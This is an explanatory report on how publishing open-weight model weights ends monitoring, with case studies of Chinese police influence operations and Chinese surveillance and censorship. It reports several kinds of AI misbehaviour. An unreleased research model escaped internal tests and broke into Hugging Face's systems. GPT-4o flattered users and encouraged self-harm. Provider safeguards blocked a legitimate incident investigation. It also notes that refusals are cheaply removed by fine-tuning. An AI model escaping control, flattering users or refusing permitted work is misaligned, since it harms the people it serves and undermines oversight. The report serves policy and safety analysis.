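# Open-weight AI models that cannot be monitored, and their use by criminals and repressive governments

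## What developers lose when model weights are published

An open-weight AI model is a model whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the billions of numbers that software adjusts during training until the model's predictions fit its training data. To produce an answer, a computer does arithmetic with these numbers on the user's text. Anyone with the weights and a powerful enough machine can run the model without connecting to the company that trained it. Well-known examples include Meta's Llama models, DeepSeek's R1, Alibaba's Qwen models and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Users usually download them from a model repository, a website such as Hugging Face that offers weights and modified versions.

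A closed model stays on servers controlled by its developer or a company the developer has authorised. Users reach it through an app or from their own programs, without holding a copy of the model. Anthropic's Claude works this way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, describes several degrees of access between full secrecy and full openness. "Open-weight" is a more exact term for downloadable models than the common "open source", because most are released without their training code and data, and some, such as Llama, have licences that restrict use.

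Publishing weights lets researchers, small companies and poorer countries use a technology they could not afford to build. It also makes the technology available to fraudsters and to governments that persecute their critics, and the developer can then do very little about what any of them do with it.

### A harmful request on a closed service

Suppose a man asks a chatbot to help him plan an attack on a neighbour. On a closed service, he first needs an account, which the provider can later block. Many providers also use separate filters to check what he sends and what the model is about to return. The model itself may decline because of refusal training, which teaches it to decline harmful requests without removing the underlying knowledge. If the provider keeps logs, its staff can later read the whole conversation and the man's other conversations.

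Monitoring is a provider's inspection of prompts, outputs and accounts to find misuse and act on it. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company does this. Automated systems flag accounts using classifiers, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares files with digital fingerprints of known illegal material. Trained reviewers then read the flagged conversation in context and dismiss the case, escalate it or ban the user. A ban can cover the user's other accounts, and OpenAI tries to stop the same person from opening new ones. The user can appeal. If conversations point to an imminent and credible risk to other people, OpenAI notifies the police.

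Monitoring gives a provider information it can act on, but the provider may fail to use it well. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI's vice president of global policy wrote that an automated system had flagged a ChatGPT account in June 2025, and that the company had banned it after human review (O'Leary, 2026). OpenAI did not tell the police because the reviewers saw no credible and imminent planning. The account's owner later killed people in a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI found a second account only after the shooter's name became public. It has since loosened its criteria for alerting the police, and O'Leary wrote that it would now refer the first account to them. Lawsuits allege that OpenAI's global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert the police, which the company denies (Bond, 2026).

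### The same request on a private computer

Now suppose the man downloads an open-weight model and runs it at home. This is local deployment, which means running a model on hardware the user controls, so that no outside provider sees the prompts. He needs no account. The developer may have published filters with the model. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) say such filters are well worth publishing, but anyone who runs the model can easily switch them off. Any log is stored on the man's own disk. Nobody reviews the conversation, so nobody bans him or calls the police, who would have to learn of the plan in some other way.

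Refusal training is the only one of the developer's safeguards that remains in a downloaded copy of the model, because it changed the weights themselves. It lasts as long as neither the user nor whoever prepared the copy removes it.

### When another company hosts the model

Large models need expensive hardware, and many users of open-weight models rent it. An inference provider is a company that runs models, including other developers' open-weight models, for paying customers. Customers' prompts pass through its machines, so it could do most of the monitoring that the developer of a closed model does.

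Whether a host monitors how customers use an open-weight model is largely a business decision. The terms of one host, VESSL, allow it to run automated filters on inputs and outputs to enforce its rules, but by default it keeps neither for longer than it needs to process the request. Such a filter can stop a single bad request, but it leaves investigators no record of a pattern that builds up over weeks. According to DigitalOcean's *AI Data Privacy*, the company does not store what customers send to third-party models, but customers who want Anthropic's closed models Claude Fable 5, 5.1 or 5.2 must accept 30 days' retention of prompts and outputs for safety reviews. Anthropic can insist on this because it can withhold access. A developer that has already published its weights could write a similar condition into the licence, but it could not cut off a host that ignored it, because the host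 would already have the weights.

*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) outlines a less intrusive form of monitoring, in which software keeps and inspects logs only when a highly precise detector finds something such as signs of work on a pathogen. This could work where the host itself serves the model. Customers who rent bare machines and load their own model are much harder to monitor, and the paper doubts that monitoring on the necessary scale would be lawful or commercially viable. *Beyond Training* (2026) also points out that checking every query intrudes on users far more directly than checking who is training a large model. Rules that cover only the biggest cloud companies would also miss much open-weight use.

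| Step | Closed service | Open-weight model at an inference provider | Local deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account | Developer or authorised partner can refuse or block a customer | Provider can; developer cannot | None |
| Input and output checks | Developer or partner runs them | Provider may run them | User can switch them off |
| Refusal by the model | In weights the user never holds | Depends on the version the provider loads | In weights the user can change |
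| Log | Developer or partner can keep one | Depends on the provider; some keep none | On the user's machine, if anywhere |
| Investigation, ban, report to police | Developer or partner | Provider, as far as its records reach | No provider to do it |
| Repair or withdrawal | Developer, for all users at once | Provider, for its own customers | User decides |

### Four losses

Developers who publish a model's weights can no longer see how people use it. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write that developers cannot watch deployments, detect patterns of abuse or trace a particular misuse to its source. Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models, co-wrote the framework, so it acknowledged these limits against its own interest. As substitutes, the framework lists studying abuse of comparable closed services, examining modified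 versions that people post publicly, and sharing warnings with other companies. These may reveal kinds of misuse, but developers still cannot monitor the deployments themselves. Developers also lose a reliable way to mark the model's output, since a closed service can add a hidden watermark to everything it generates, but a local user can remove the watermarking.

Second, developers lose the power to exclude users. A closed provider can turn away a suspicious customer, but anyone can download published weights. Tse and colleagues sort users into four tiers, from ordinary users who change nothing in the model up to organisations with resources like the developer's own. Most importantly, users in one tier can supply those in another. One skilled team can produce a stripped model, meaning an open-weight model whose refusals someone has removed, and post it for everyone else. Sellers and users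 often call such models "uncensored". An offender's lack of technical skill therefore offers little protection. Lack of money is a stronger barrier, at least for the largest models, and Tse and colleagues expect misuse of those to be concentrated among well-resourced actors. Such an actor is more likely to be a state security agency than a lone swindler, although a swindler can also rent computing power.

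Developers also lose the ability to change the model people are running, which could protect users even when the developer doesn't know who they are. Casper and colleagues recount that in April 2025, outside evaluators found that after an update, OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to an earlier version, and because the model ran on servers it controlled, users did not have to do anything. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. A criminal has good reason to keep the old version, and a busy company may never notice the new one.

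Finally, the developer cannot recall the model. Casper and colleagues contrast the GPT-4o episode with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from the same company that had more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face when they wrote. The company could not roll back those copies. Repositories can delete a dangerous model from their own sites, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to casual misuse, but anyone who kept a copy can still run it or post it elsewhere. Stripped models persist through copies in other accounts and formats, according to *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026). A company that mistakenly keeps a model closed can publish it a year later and lose a year of benefits, but it cannot undo a mistaken decision to publish.

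### Why users can remove refusals

A model learns most of what it knows early in training, from trillions of words and word fragments. Refusal training comes later and mostly changes how the model responds to certain requests, leaving the earlier knowledge in place.

Anyone who has a model's weights can fine-tune it, which means training it further on selected data to change what it does. A hospital could fine-tune a general model to write medical notes, but the same process can teach a model to answer questions that its developer taught it to decline. The refusals are encoded as numbers in the weights file, like everything else the model learned, and have no separate protection, so further training can change them. Fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards by accident. Tse and colleagues cite research in which this happened with ordinary, harmless data.

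Tamper resistance is how well a safeguard inside the weights survives deliberate attempts to remove it. So far, most safeguards survive badly. According to Casper and colleagues, the best result that held up under outside testing was resistance to several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning, each step being one small adjustment of the weights. They add that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data holds up better, since a user cannot recover knowledge that the model never had. Removing safeguards makes a model comply with harmful requests but does not give it knowledge it lacks. The user would have to supply that through more training or through documents for the model to read.

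Closed models can be abused too. Bengio and colleagues report that people who try to get around safeguards still succeed at a high rate, often just by wording a request cleverly. Some providers also sell fine-tuning as a service, and researchers have used it to remove safeguards. But the provider of a closed model can see these attempts and fix the weakness for all users.

### What users gain

Developers cannot see how a downloaded model is used, which also protects users' privacy. A law firm or a clinic can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending clients' files to another company. Users also avoid the expense of training a model, which runs to hundreds of millions of dollars for leading ones, and they can adapt it to a minority language or a specialist task that a big developer would not bother with. Researchers sometimes cannot do their work without the weights, because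 questions about what happens inside a model are hard to answer through a chat window. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek's R1 allowed independent safety research on a model close to the frontier.

Open weights also make users less dependent on a few firms, though perhaps not by as much as enthusiasts think. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (2026) argues that running models locally reduces dependence on the big cloud companies but creates a new dependence on Hugging Face, where users find models and whose tools convert and load them.

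Hugging Face benefited from open weights in July 2026, after an autonomous AI agent broke into part of its systems. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff wanted AI help with a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions and first tried leading closed models. The providers' safeguards blocked the work because the log was full of real attack commands and the safeguards could not tell an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, on their own machines. They finished in hours a job that would usually take days, without sending the attacker's data or the stolen credentials outside the company. Hugging Face advised other defenders to keep a vetted model of their own in reserve, but said the episode was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) says that nothing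 in the case suggests that publishing more weights would have prevented the break-in.

Bengio and colleagues argue that open weights help research and innovation, especially for people with few resources, but that their safeguards are easier to remove, their use is harder to monitor and their release is irreversible. They conclude that for models not capable enough to be dangerous, the benefits may outweigh the added risk, depending on how much risk decision-makers will tolerate. That condition gets harder to meet as open-weight models improve, and Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best of them trailed the best closed models by less than a year.

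### Marginal risk and missing records

A criminal who uses an open-weight model might have managed just as well with a search engine. Uplift is the help a model gives beyond what the same person could get from other available sources. Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to that already posed by existing models and other tools, measured as the expected harm with the release minus the expected harm without it. If a new model only repeats what people can already get easily from older ones, its marginal risk is close to zero, even if its answers look alarming.

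Assessing only the risk added by each release can hide a large cumulative increase. If each of ten successive models raises some risk by 5% over the level its predecessor left, the risk after the tenth is 63% higher than at the start. Bengio and colleagues warn of this kind of accumulation, which a developer will miss by always comparing a new model with the latest rival.

Estimating how much harm a model adds means comparing the harm that occurs with the harm that would have occurred without the model. Nobody can observe what would have happened without it, and for open-weight models even the harm that does occur can barely be observed. A closed provider can at least count the accounts it bans and the abuse it reports. Anthropic (2026) reports in its *Transparency Hub* that it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026 and reversed about 42,000 bans on appeal. Over the same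 six months it sent 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the American clearing house for reports of child sexual exploitation. The figures are rough, and the bans do not measure harm because they include breaches of Anthropic's rules on which countries it serves. No such figures exist for downloaded models. A repository can count downloads, but a downloaded model may be used for many frauds or never used at all.

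A model with no reported misuse may be harmless, or its misuse may have gone unobserved. Counts of known cases will also tend to make closed models look worse, because their providers can detect misuse and report it. When investigators do find an AI-assisted crime, they often cannot tell which model the criminal used. In its July disclosure, Hugging Face said it did not know whether its attacker had used a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight one. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* recounts that OpenAI's own investigation found in August that the attack had come mainly from neither, but from an unreleased OpenAI research model that had broken out during internal tests of its hacking ability. If the attacker had run a downloaded model, no developer would have had the records to identify it.

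## Chinese police and the online harassment of dissidents

In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned a ChatGPT account linked to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement. The user had asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on "cyber special operations", the user's name for covert campaigns against critics of the Chinese Communist Party at home and abroad. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), the reports mentioned open-weight models that the police ran on their own machines. OpenAI learned of those models only because the user named them in requests to ChatGPT, which runs on closed models.

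### The campaign against Sanae Takaichi

In mid-October 2025 the user asked ChatGPT to help plan an operation to discredit Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia and who later became prime minister. The request already contained most of a plan, in six parts. Operators would post negative comments about her, and would pose as foreign residents in emails to Japanese politicians complaining about her stance on immigration. They would also stir up anger about the cost of living, accuse her of far-right leanings, encourage resentment of American tariffs, and post favourable comments about life in Inner Mongolia. ChatGPT refused to advise on the plan, and the user did not reply.

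About two weeks later the user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report. The operation had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. The report covered five of the six topics, leaving out Inner Mongolia. According to the report, the operators had also asked Japanese influencers for support and launched a set of hashtags. OpenAI searched for one that translates as "right-wing symbiont" and found it spreading in small quantities on X, Blogspot and the Japanese art site Pixiv from late October. It appeared next to memes about Takaichi's supposed far-right connections and the harm US tariffs were doing to Japanese farmers. In November, accounts posting the same memes used a version of the hashtag in more idiomatic Japanese.

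Hardly anyone saw the campaign. By 28 November, none of the YouTube videos OpenAI found had more than four views. Posts on X and Pixiv typically drew no reaction, and the most-viewed meme on Pixiv reached 108 views. OpenAI probably missed part of the campaign, since the user wrote that the platforms had taken down almost 200 of its accounts in the first few days.

### What the user said about the wider programme

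The campaign against Takaichi was a small part of what the user described. One report put the number of operators in the user's province at 300, and others referred to similar teams in other provinces. The operators used thousands of accounts, many of them fake, and had written millions of posts on Chinese networks and tens of thousands on foreign ones. The user mentioned more than 100 tactics in all, many of which used the platforms' rules against dissidents. For instance, operators would post abuse under a critic's tweets, provoke him into arguing back, and file thousands of complaints about his replies.

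Police also pressured people offline. The user described how a young woman in China was arrested and interrogated on suspicion of posting a pro-Taiwan tweet, and explained how officers might make false accusations to a suspect's employer or landlord. In another case, plain-clothes officers put up hostile posters near the homes of a critic's relatives, photographed them, and circulated the pictures online as if the posters were authentic. Abroad, operators posed as US immigration officials to warn a dissident that their public statements had broken the law. They also forged US county court documents, hoping to get a social media platform to take down an account, but did not complete the attempt.

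According to the user, the police used AI for monitoring, profiling, translation, writing and paperwork. According to one monthly report, teams in the province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, which are Chinese open-weight language models, and YOLOv8, which recognises objects in images. This does not establish that any of the three models wrote posts about Takaichi or anyone else.

The user reported that one unit had made over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms, and that fewer than 150 of those posts, or about 0.3%, had received more than 300 shares or comments. People reporting on their own unit have little reason to invent such a poor figure. But the user also claimed that some dissidents had lost followers, posted less or given up, and harassment can do that even if only its target sees it. OpenAI's *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense*, a newsletter from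 the company's policy staff, says the low engagement is beside the point and the real finding is that a permanent police bureaucracy exists for this work. That seems right for the dissidents but is less convincing for the Takaichi campaign, which needed the Japanese public to read it.

### What OpenAI could check

CyberScoop's *Chinese group's ChatGPT use reveals worldwide harassment campaign against critics* points out that all of this comes from a single account. OpenAI's investigators compared the user's claims with what they could find online.

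| The user's claim | What OpenAI found in public | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Hashtag campaign against Takaichi | The same rare hashtag from late October 2025, with matching themes | Which model, if any, wrote the posts |
| A website publishing personal details of over 20 dissidents | A site whose logo carries the exact name the user gave | Little; OpenAI had linked the site to a Chinese network in 2024 |
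| A false report that the dissident Jie Lijian had died | Voice of America's 2023 account of mass-posted obituaries and gravestones | Who ran the accounts |
| Complaints and lookalike accounts aimed at the dissident Hui Bo | A restriction on Hui's X account, and several impostors in search results | Whether the complaints caused the restriction |
| Fake Bluesky accounts in dissidents' names | Five accounts resembling Hui's, all created on 5 December 2024 | Who created them |
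| 300 operators in one province | Nothing | Everything |
| Impersonation of US officials, forged court papers | Nothing | Everything |
| Local use of DeepSeek-R1, Qwen2.5 and YOLOv8 | Nothing | Everything |

The fake obituaries and the website are weak evidence that the user had inside knowledge, since anyone who followed the news could have known about them. The Takaichi hashtag is much better evidence, because the user mentioned it when it had only just appeared and almost nobody had seen it. OpenAI also found an X account that used the hashtag in November and had spent part of January insulting Li Ying, a dissident known as "Teacher Li", and the human-rights group Safeguard Defenders. The user had described attacks on both.

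The figures for staff and accounts are less reliable because they come from reports that seem to have been meant for superiors, and people exaggerate in such reports. OpenAI later caught Russian operatives using ChatGPT for the same kind of paperwork and found them taking credit for events they had not caused, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

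OpenAI writes that it cannot independently confirm the claim about local models. It adds that it had earlier caught users in China trying to use open-weight models to monitor social media and write phishing emails, which makes the claim plausible. According to Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says*, the Takaichi campaign went ahead "likely using locally hosted Chinese AI models", but in its written report OpenAI concludes only that the campaign seems to have gone ahead without ChatGPT. One Pixiv account had labelled four of its five cartoons as AI-generated, and OpenAI does not think its own models made them. The operators therefore probably used another image generator, which could as easily have been a closed service as a downloaded model.

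OpenAI has an interest in how people read this case because it sells access to closed models and competes with the makers of DeepSeek and Qwen. It benefits from a story in which ChatGPT refuses to help the Chinese police and Chinese open-weight models are available instead. In its newsletter, OpenAI also argues that the advantage in AI will go partly to whoever sets the "norms, guardrails, and accountability" for its use. Outsiders can check the hashtags but not the prompts. In its favour, OpenAI says in the report what it could not confirm, and it discloses the embarrassing fact that ChatGPT helped a repressive police force with its paperwork.

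### What the refusal and the logs achieved

The refusal had little observable effect. The user already had the main lines of attack, and five of them appeared in the status report two weeks later. ChatGPT might have written a better plan, but that might not have attracted more readers. In a Russian operation that OpenAI describes in the same report, six X accounts posted tweets that ChatGPT had written in response to a single prompt. The most successful tweet got over 150,000 views, from an account with more than 600,000 followers, and the least successful got 57, from an account with 827. The difference in followers probably mattered more than the wording.

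An operator can also try another model if one refuses. In *InfoOps Bench*, Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026) asked 17 models to write social media posts promoting harmful claims from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state-linked sources. Claude Haiku 4.5 produced a post that kept the claim intact or made it worse in 9.0% of responses, compared with 44.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 61.7% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and about 91% for Mistral's Ministral 14B. None of the prompts mentioned propaganda or the claim's source, whereas the Chinese user had told ChatGPT what the plan was for. A more careful person might have got further by asking for one harmless-looking comment at a time. Quelle and colleagues also found that most of the Chinese models were far less likely to write posts when a well-founded claim was critical of China, so a dissident may get less help from those models than the police do.

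OpenAI learned far more from the requests ChatGPT granted than from those it refused. Investigators got the programme's name, claimed staffing and methods from the status reports ChatGPT edited, along with a hashtag they could search for. If ChatGPT had refused that work too, the user might have stopped using it sooner, and OpenAI would have learned less. How often a model refuses requests may therefore be a poor measure of a safeguard. The ban only took an editing tool away from one person in the programme.

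Publishing what the logs contained lets others act. In *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, Brandt discusses a Russia-linked operation that used ChatGPT to promote a fake research institute. OpenAI shared information with Meta, which then disrupted related activity on Facebook and Instagram. Brandt, a former director of the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, argues that AI companies see activity that platforms and governments may miss, and that they should report on it routinely, as social media companies have learned to do.

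### If the user had never opened ChatGPT

Outsiders would still have known that Chinese police harass dissidents online. In 2023 the US Department of Justice accused Chinese officers of using fake accounts to threaten activists in the United States and elsewhere. The same year, Meta attributed "Spamouflage", a large network of fake accounts, to people associated with Chinese law enforcement. Someone might also have come across the Takaichi memes, but a handful of cartoons with almost no views would have given them little reason to investigate, or to connect the cartoons with a police team that also sends officers to put up posters outside people's homes. Outsiders would not have learned the staffing figures, the list of tactics or the names of the local models.

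Researchers can still catch some campaigns that run on local models, because propaganda has to appear in public to have any effect. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* presents evidence that CopyCop, a Russian influence network, generates its content with self-hosted, uncensored models based on Meta's Llama 3. In its full report, the security firm (Recorded Future, 2025) was able to identify, without logs from any AI provider, two such versions that CopyCop was "likely" using to write articles.

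Tests suggest that this kind of detection could become more systematic. In *TeleTwin* (2026), researchers planted AI-written campaigns in a simulation of the messaging platform Telegram. Software that looked for identical texts did no better than chance once each channel posted its own paraphrase, but software that compared the meaning of posts across languages did much better. When the campaign posted its message four times a day on each channel, this second method could catch 80% of the campaign channels while wrongly flagging at most 0.3% of ordinary ones. Real operators can post less often, and they can adapt once they know what the software looks for. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025) found that fully automated influence operations can already run on ordinary local computers, but that AI personas behave so consistently over time that this could give them away. That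 result comes from short English replies in one debating forum.

Even very good detection of this sort would find groups of accounts pushing the same message but would not reveal who employed the operators, how many there were, or whom they visited offline.

### Schneier's forecast

The security expert Bruce Schneier had predicted in June 2025 that providers would soon lose sight of such operations. Commenting on an earlier OpenAI threat report, Schneier (2025) wrote in *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI* that such reports would be possible only briefly. The models had not been good enough for this work a year earlier, he wrote, and "next year the threat actors will run their AI models locally".

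The first part of the forecast was partly right, and early. Recorded Future published its evidence on CopyCop three months later, and the Chinese user's reports, if true, show provincial police trying out local models in the same year. But the window did not close in 2026. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), published in June, covers two more groups of accounts that probably originated in China. One seems to have belonged to staff of a private technology company working for provincial governments. They had ChatGPT write comments blaming data centres for Americans' electricity bills. They also asked it for insults against Teacher Li, but it refused. Users in the other group used the vocabulary of China's public security system, and their requests included help designing software to monitor "key persons" online. ChatGPT gave general advice about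 storing data but none about collecting it.

OpenAI called it "ironic" that the operators had used American AI to attack American AI, and could not say why they had not chosen Chinese models. The company had a stake in this case too, because fake accounts that probably belonged to the second network had been spreading false stories about a leak of ChatGPT users' data.

In October 2026 OpenAI published *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, on a Russian and an Iranian campaign. The Russians mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, much as the Chinese user had. Darren Linvill of Clemson University, who studies online influence operations, told NPR that they were looking for a shortcut, like many office workers, and that it "helped get them caught". Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, notes that they had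 to connect through VPNs, which disguise a user's location, because OpenAI does not allow access from Russia. Convenience and quality seem to have outweighed the risk of exposure, at least for these people.

So Schneier was wrong about how quickly and completely visibility would end. It is much harder to tell whether visibility is shrinking, because a provider sees only the operators who still use its service, and may see only part of their work. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) had already noted that the people OpenAI caught were increasingly using several models. The most careful operators have the most reason to move to local models first. If they do, providers' reports will increasingly describe the careless ones, and will make state propagandists look clumsier and more dependent on American chatbots than they are. Finding the others would take evidence from outside the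 AI companies, such as leaked documents, defectors or the kind of investigation that exposed CopyCop.

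## DeepSeek and Qwen in Chinese policing, surveillance and censorship

The ChatGPT user who described the campaign against Takaichi also claimed that provincial police had tried DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 on their own machines. OpenAI could not confirm this. Other uses are better documented. Since February 2025, Chinese police forces, prisons and prosecutors have announced that they use DeepSeek's models, and local governments have published tenders for cameras with AI built in. It is harder to tell how well any of this works, or whether the Chinese state needed published weights to do it.

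### What the models add to cameras and databases

Chinese police have used facial recognition and number-plate readers since the mid-2010s. Officers using the older systems had to supply a picture to find footage of someone. *China overhauls world's biggest surveillance network with advanced AI*, a Financial Times investigation (Olcott, 2026), describes newer products from Hikvision, China's largest video surveillance company, that find footage from a written description such as "a woman wearing a red hat".

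This kind of search typically relies on a vision-language model, which learns from images paired with text. The software converts each video frame and the officer's query into lists of numbers. The model is trained to give a picture and a fitting description similar numbers, so the software can return the frames closest to the query. Police could therefore search without knowing whom they are looking for, for example by asking for everyone who held up a blank sheet of paper, as demonstrators did in the 2022 protests against Covid lockdowns. The new cameras also alert police automatically when a crowd forms or someone enters a closed area.

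DeepSeek-R1 reads only text, so it cannot analyse footage directly, but it can process details that other software extracts from footage, such as number plates, times and places, along with interview notes and complaints. Combining such records does not require a language model. The Human Rights Foundation, a New York group that campaigns against authoritarian governments, describes an unsecured dashboard, apparently built for police in Zhangjiakou, with nearly 12,000 entries on foreigners and others, including journalists. It combined passport details, addresses, finances and relationships with camera images. A language model could let an officer search a database like this in ordinary language, including text that has not been sorted into fields, and get a written summary.

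Prosecutors in Shanghai also use models to check their own staff. According to *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), the prosecutors' case-handling system reviews evidence and recommends sentences. If it recommends prison and the prosecutor prefers probation, the prosecutor has to explain why and fill in an approval form. Defendants have much less chance to object. Two academics who studied an older Shanghai system from the inside found that prosecutors told defendants its final recommendation but not what data or methods it used.

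### Announcements, pilots and tenders

Ryan and colleagues, who work with the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, collected examples from official announcements, state media and procurement documents. In February 2025 Hangzhou announced that it had added DeepSeek-R1 to its "City Brain", a platform that pools data from across the city and has helped police find fugitives. The same month, police in Weiyuan County, Gansu province, said their DeepSeek system could analyse suspects' movements and the features of vehicles. Many other police bureaus made similar announcements. Fujian's prison administration said it was using DeepSeek to profile prisoners based on their communications, family backgrounds and risk assessments. A compulsory drug treatment centre in Wuhan said its DeepSeek system alerts staff to "abnormal emotional fluctuations".

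The officials and vendors making these claims have reasons to exaggerate, since officials want to look advanced and vendors want to sell. Ryan and colleagues acknowledge this, and they did not check the claims in detail. In the New York Times article *China's security state sells an AI dream*, Wang describes companies pitching AI to police officers in a Beijing hotel ballroom.

The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, published in October 2025, gives a more modest picture. Its sources include articles in Chinese police journals that propose using DeepSeek to analyse video, predict trouble and help officers on the street. It concludes that most of these uses were still pilots and that police mostly used DeepSeek for drafting documents and other basic tasks. It cites Minxin Pei's 2024 book *The Sentinel State* for this conclusion, but DeepSeek did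 not release R1 until January 2025. The book can therefore support the point that local policing depends on manpower, but not a claim about how officers used R1. The conclusion is still plausible, because drafting is among the easiest things to do with a language model and the police user whom OpenAI caught also wanted help with reports.

The 12 tenders that Olcott examined are better evidence of what police buy. Their budgets ranged from just under 1 million yuan to about 10 million yuan (roughly $1.5 million) per district. Yaodu, in Sichuan, set aside 900,000 yuan for 175 cameras with software to detect abnormal behaviour. Police in Datong wanted cameras that recognise a person's gender, posture and clothing. These sums are small compared with the 300 billion yuan that analysts think China spent on the first generation of equipment. New AI cameras can cost three times as much as older ones,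 so some authorities keep their cameras and replace only the servers that collect the footage. Industry executives told Olcott that police in Hangzhou already had upgraded equipment and that it saved them a lot of time.

Olcott names Hikvision and Huawei products but neither DeepSeek nor Qwen. The tenders are therefore evidence of demand for AI surveillance, but they don't establish that open-weight models meet it. The last three rows of the table come from Olcott and the others from Ryan and colleagues.

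| System | Model named | Weights published | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hangzhou City Brain | DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | Announced as integrated, February 2025 |
| Weiyuan County police platform | DeepSeek | Yes | Announced, February 2025 |
| Fujian prisoner profiles | DeepSeek | Yes | Under construction, March 2025 |
| Wuhan drug treatment centre | DeepSeek | Yes | In use, according to the centre |
| Shanghai prosecutors' case system | DeepSeek and others without names | DeepSeek's, yes | In use; DeepSeek added March 2025 |
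| Shanghai's older "206 System" | None; iFlytek built it | Unknown | In use since 2019 |
| Baidu's censorship platform | Ernie | Some versions | On sale |
| Hikvision's search by description | None | Unknown | On sale |
| Yaodu cameras | None | Unknown | Tender |
| Datong police cameras | None | Unknown | Tender |

Even an agency that names DeepSeek as a model it has "integrated" may not have downloaded it, because Chinese cloud companies also host DeepSeek's models and the agency could be renting access. Qwen hardly appears in the public evidence on policing, and its best-documented role is in military procurement.

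### Models as censors

Chinese law makes internet companies responsible for what their users post, so they need to check huge amounts of text, images and video. Tencent and Baidu sell tools for this to smaller companies. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026) describes a leaked dataset from a server linked to Baidu, with prompts for language models to sort posts into 38 categories for "public opinion monitoring". Military, social and political posts had the highest priority. Language models can catch criticism that contains no banned word because they process whole sentences.

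Such work does not need a special model. Chinese academics have built tests of how well a model recognises text that is unsafe under Chinese rules. OpenAI's closed GPT-4o did well on these tests, and DeepSeek-R1 did much better. Remler, a former State Department adviser on AI, takes this as a sign that DeepSeek deliberately aligned R1 with the Communist Party's standards. R1 could also have scored higher because it was better at reasoning about rules in Chinese.

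Companies still hire people to judge satire and coded language. Ryan and colleagues looked at 100 job advertisements for censors from 2025. Most were for junior posts, which commonly paid 3,000 to 6,000 yuan a month. Many recruits would also report the software's mistakes to engineers. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a more basic difficulty, which scholars call the "authoritarian data problem". People who fear punishment censor themselves or invent puns and euphemisms, which leaves the state with fewer examples of open dissent to train its models on. Weber (2025) argues in *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State* that AI can reduce the party's need for police officers but that people will remain inventive and unpredictable.

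The gap is widest in minority languages. *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law* (Lopez and Ottinger, 2026) argues that only AI could do the work of enforcing a new Chinese law that applies in classrooms and homes. But Ryan and colleagues found in late 2025 that DeepSeek and other commercial models were poor at languages such as Uyghur and Tibetan, where the market is too small for companies. A government-funded laboratory at Minzu University in Beijing is instead developing models in Mongolian, Tibetan, Uyghur and Korean, partly to monitor public opinion.

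Ryan and colleagues also tested how Chinese models censor their own answers. They showed four Chinese and two American models 160 pictures on 12 sensitive topics, such as the Tiananmen Square massacre and the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong, along with control pictures of harmless subjects. They asked each model to describe each picture and its likely significance in English and in simplified and traditional Chinese.

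The results depended heavily on who hosted the model. Qwen answered fewer than 30% of the prompts with sensitive pictures when it ran on Alibaba's international cloud. On an American host it answered 98% in English, 80% in Simplified Chinese and 65% in Traditional Chinese. Z.AI's GLM answered no prompts about party leaders or Uyghur protests when it ran on Z.AI's own service, but it answered almost all of them on an American host. The filters on Alibaba's service also blocked some pictures of protests unrelated to China, such as Black Lives Matter marches.

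A downloaded copy of a Chinese model retains only the censorship that training put into its weights, as is also true of the safety measures on Western models. Qwen's weights still contain a good deal of censorship. When shown a march in support of the Dalai Lama, Qwen wrote in English about Tibetan autonomy and human rights, but in Traditional Chinese it wrote mostly about the inviolability of China's territory.

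Remler describes a US government test in which the testers ran models on their own machines and asked them 190 questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations. In Chinese, R1's score for repeating Communist Party talking points rose from 9.3% to 25.7% with an update four months after its release. American models scored between 1.4% and 3.6%. DeepSeek may therefore be building more of the censorship into the weights, where it remains even if someone else hosts the model.

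### Would China have had these tools anyway?

The Chinese state could have obtained capable models without anyone publishing them. A 2017 law obliges companies to support state intelligence work, and security agencies are good customers. By October 2024, before R1 existed, 89 judicial bodies were using Spark, the language model of the Chinese company iFlytek. Shanghai's prosecutors had started training models on legal documents in 2023. Police also don't need open weights to keep their data in-house, because a company can install a closed model on their machines. Baidu already offers this for its censorship software.

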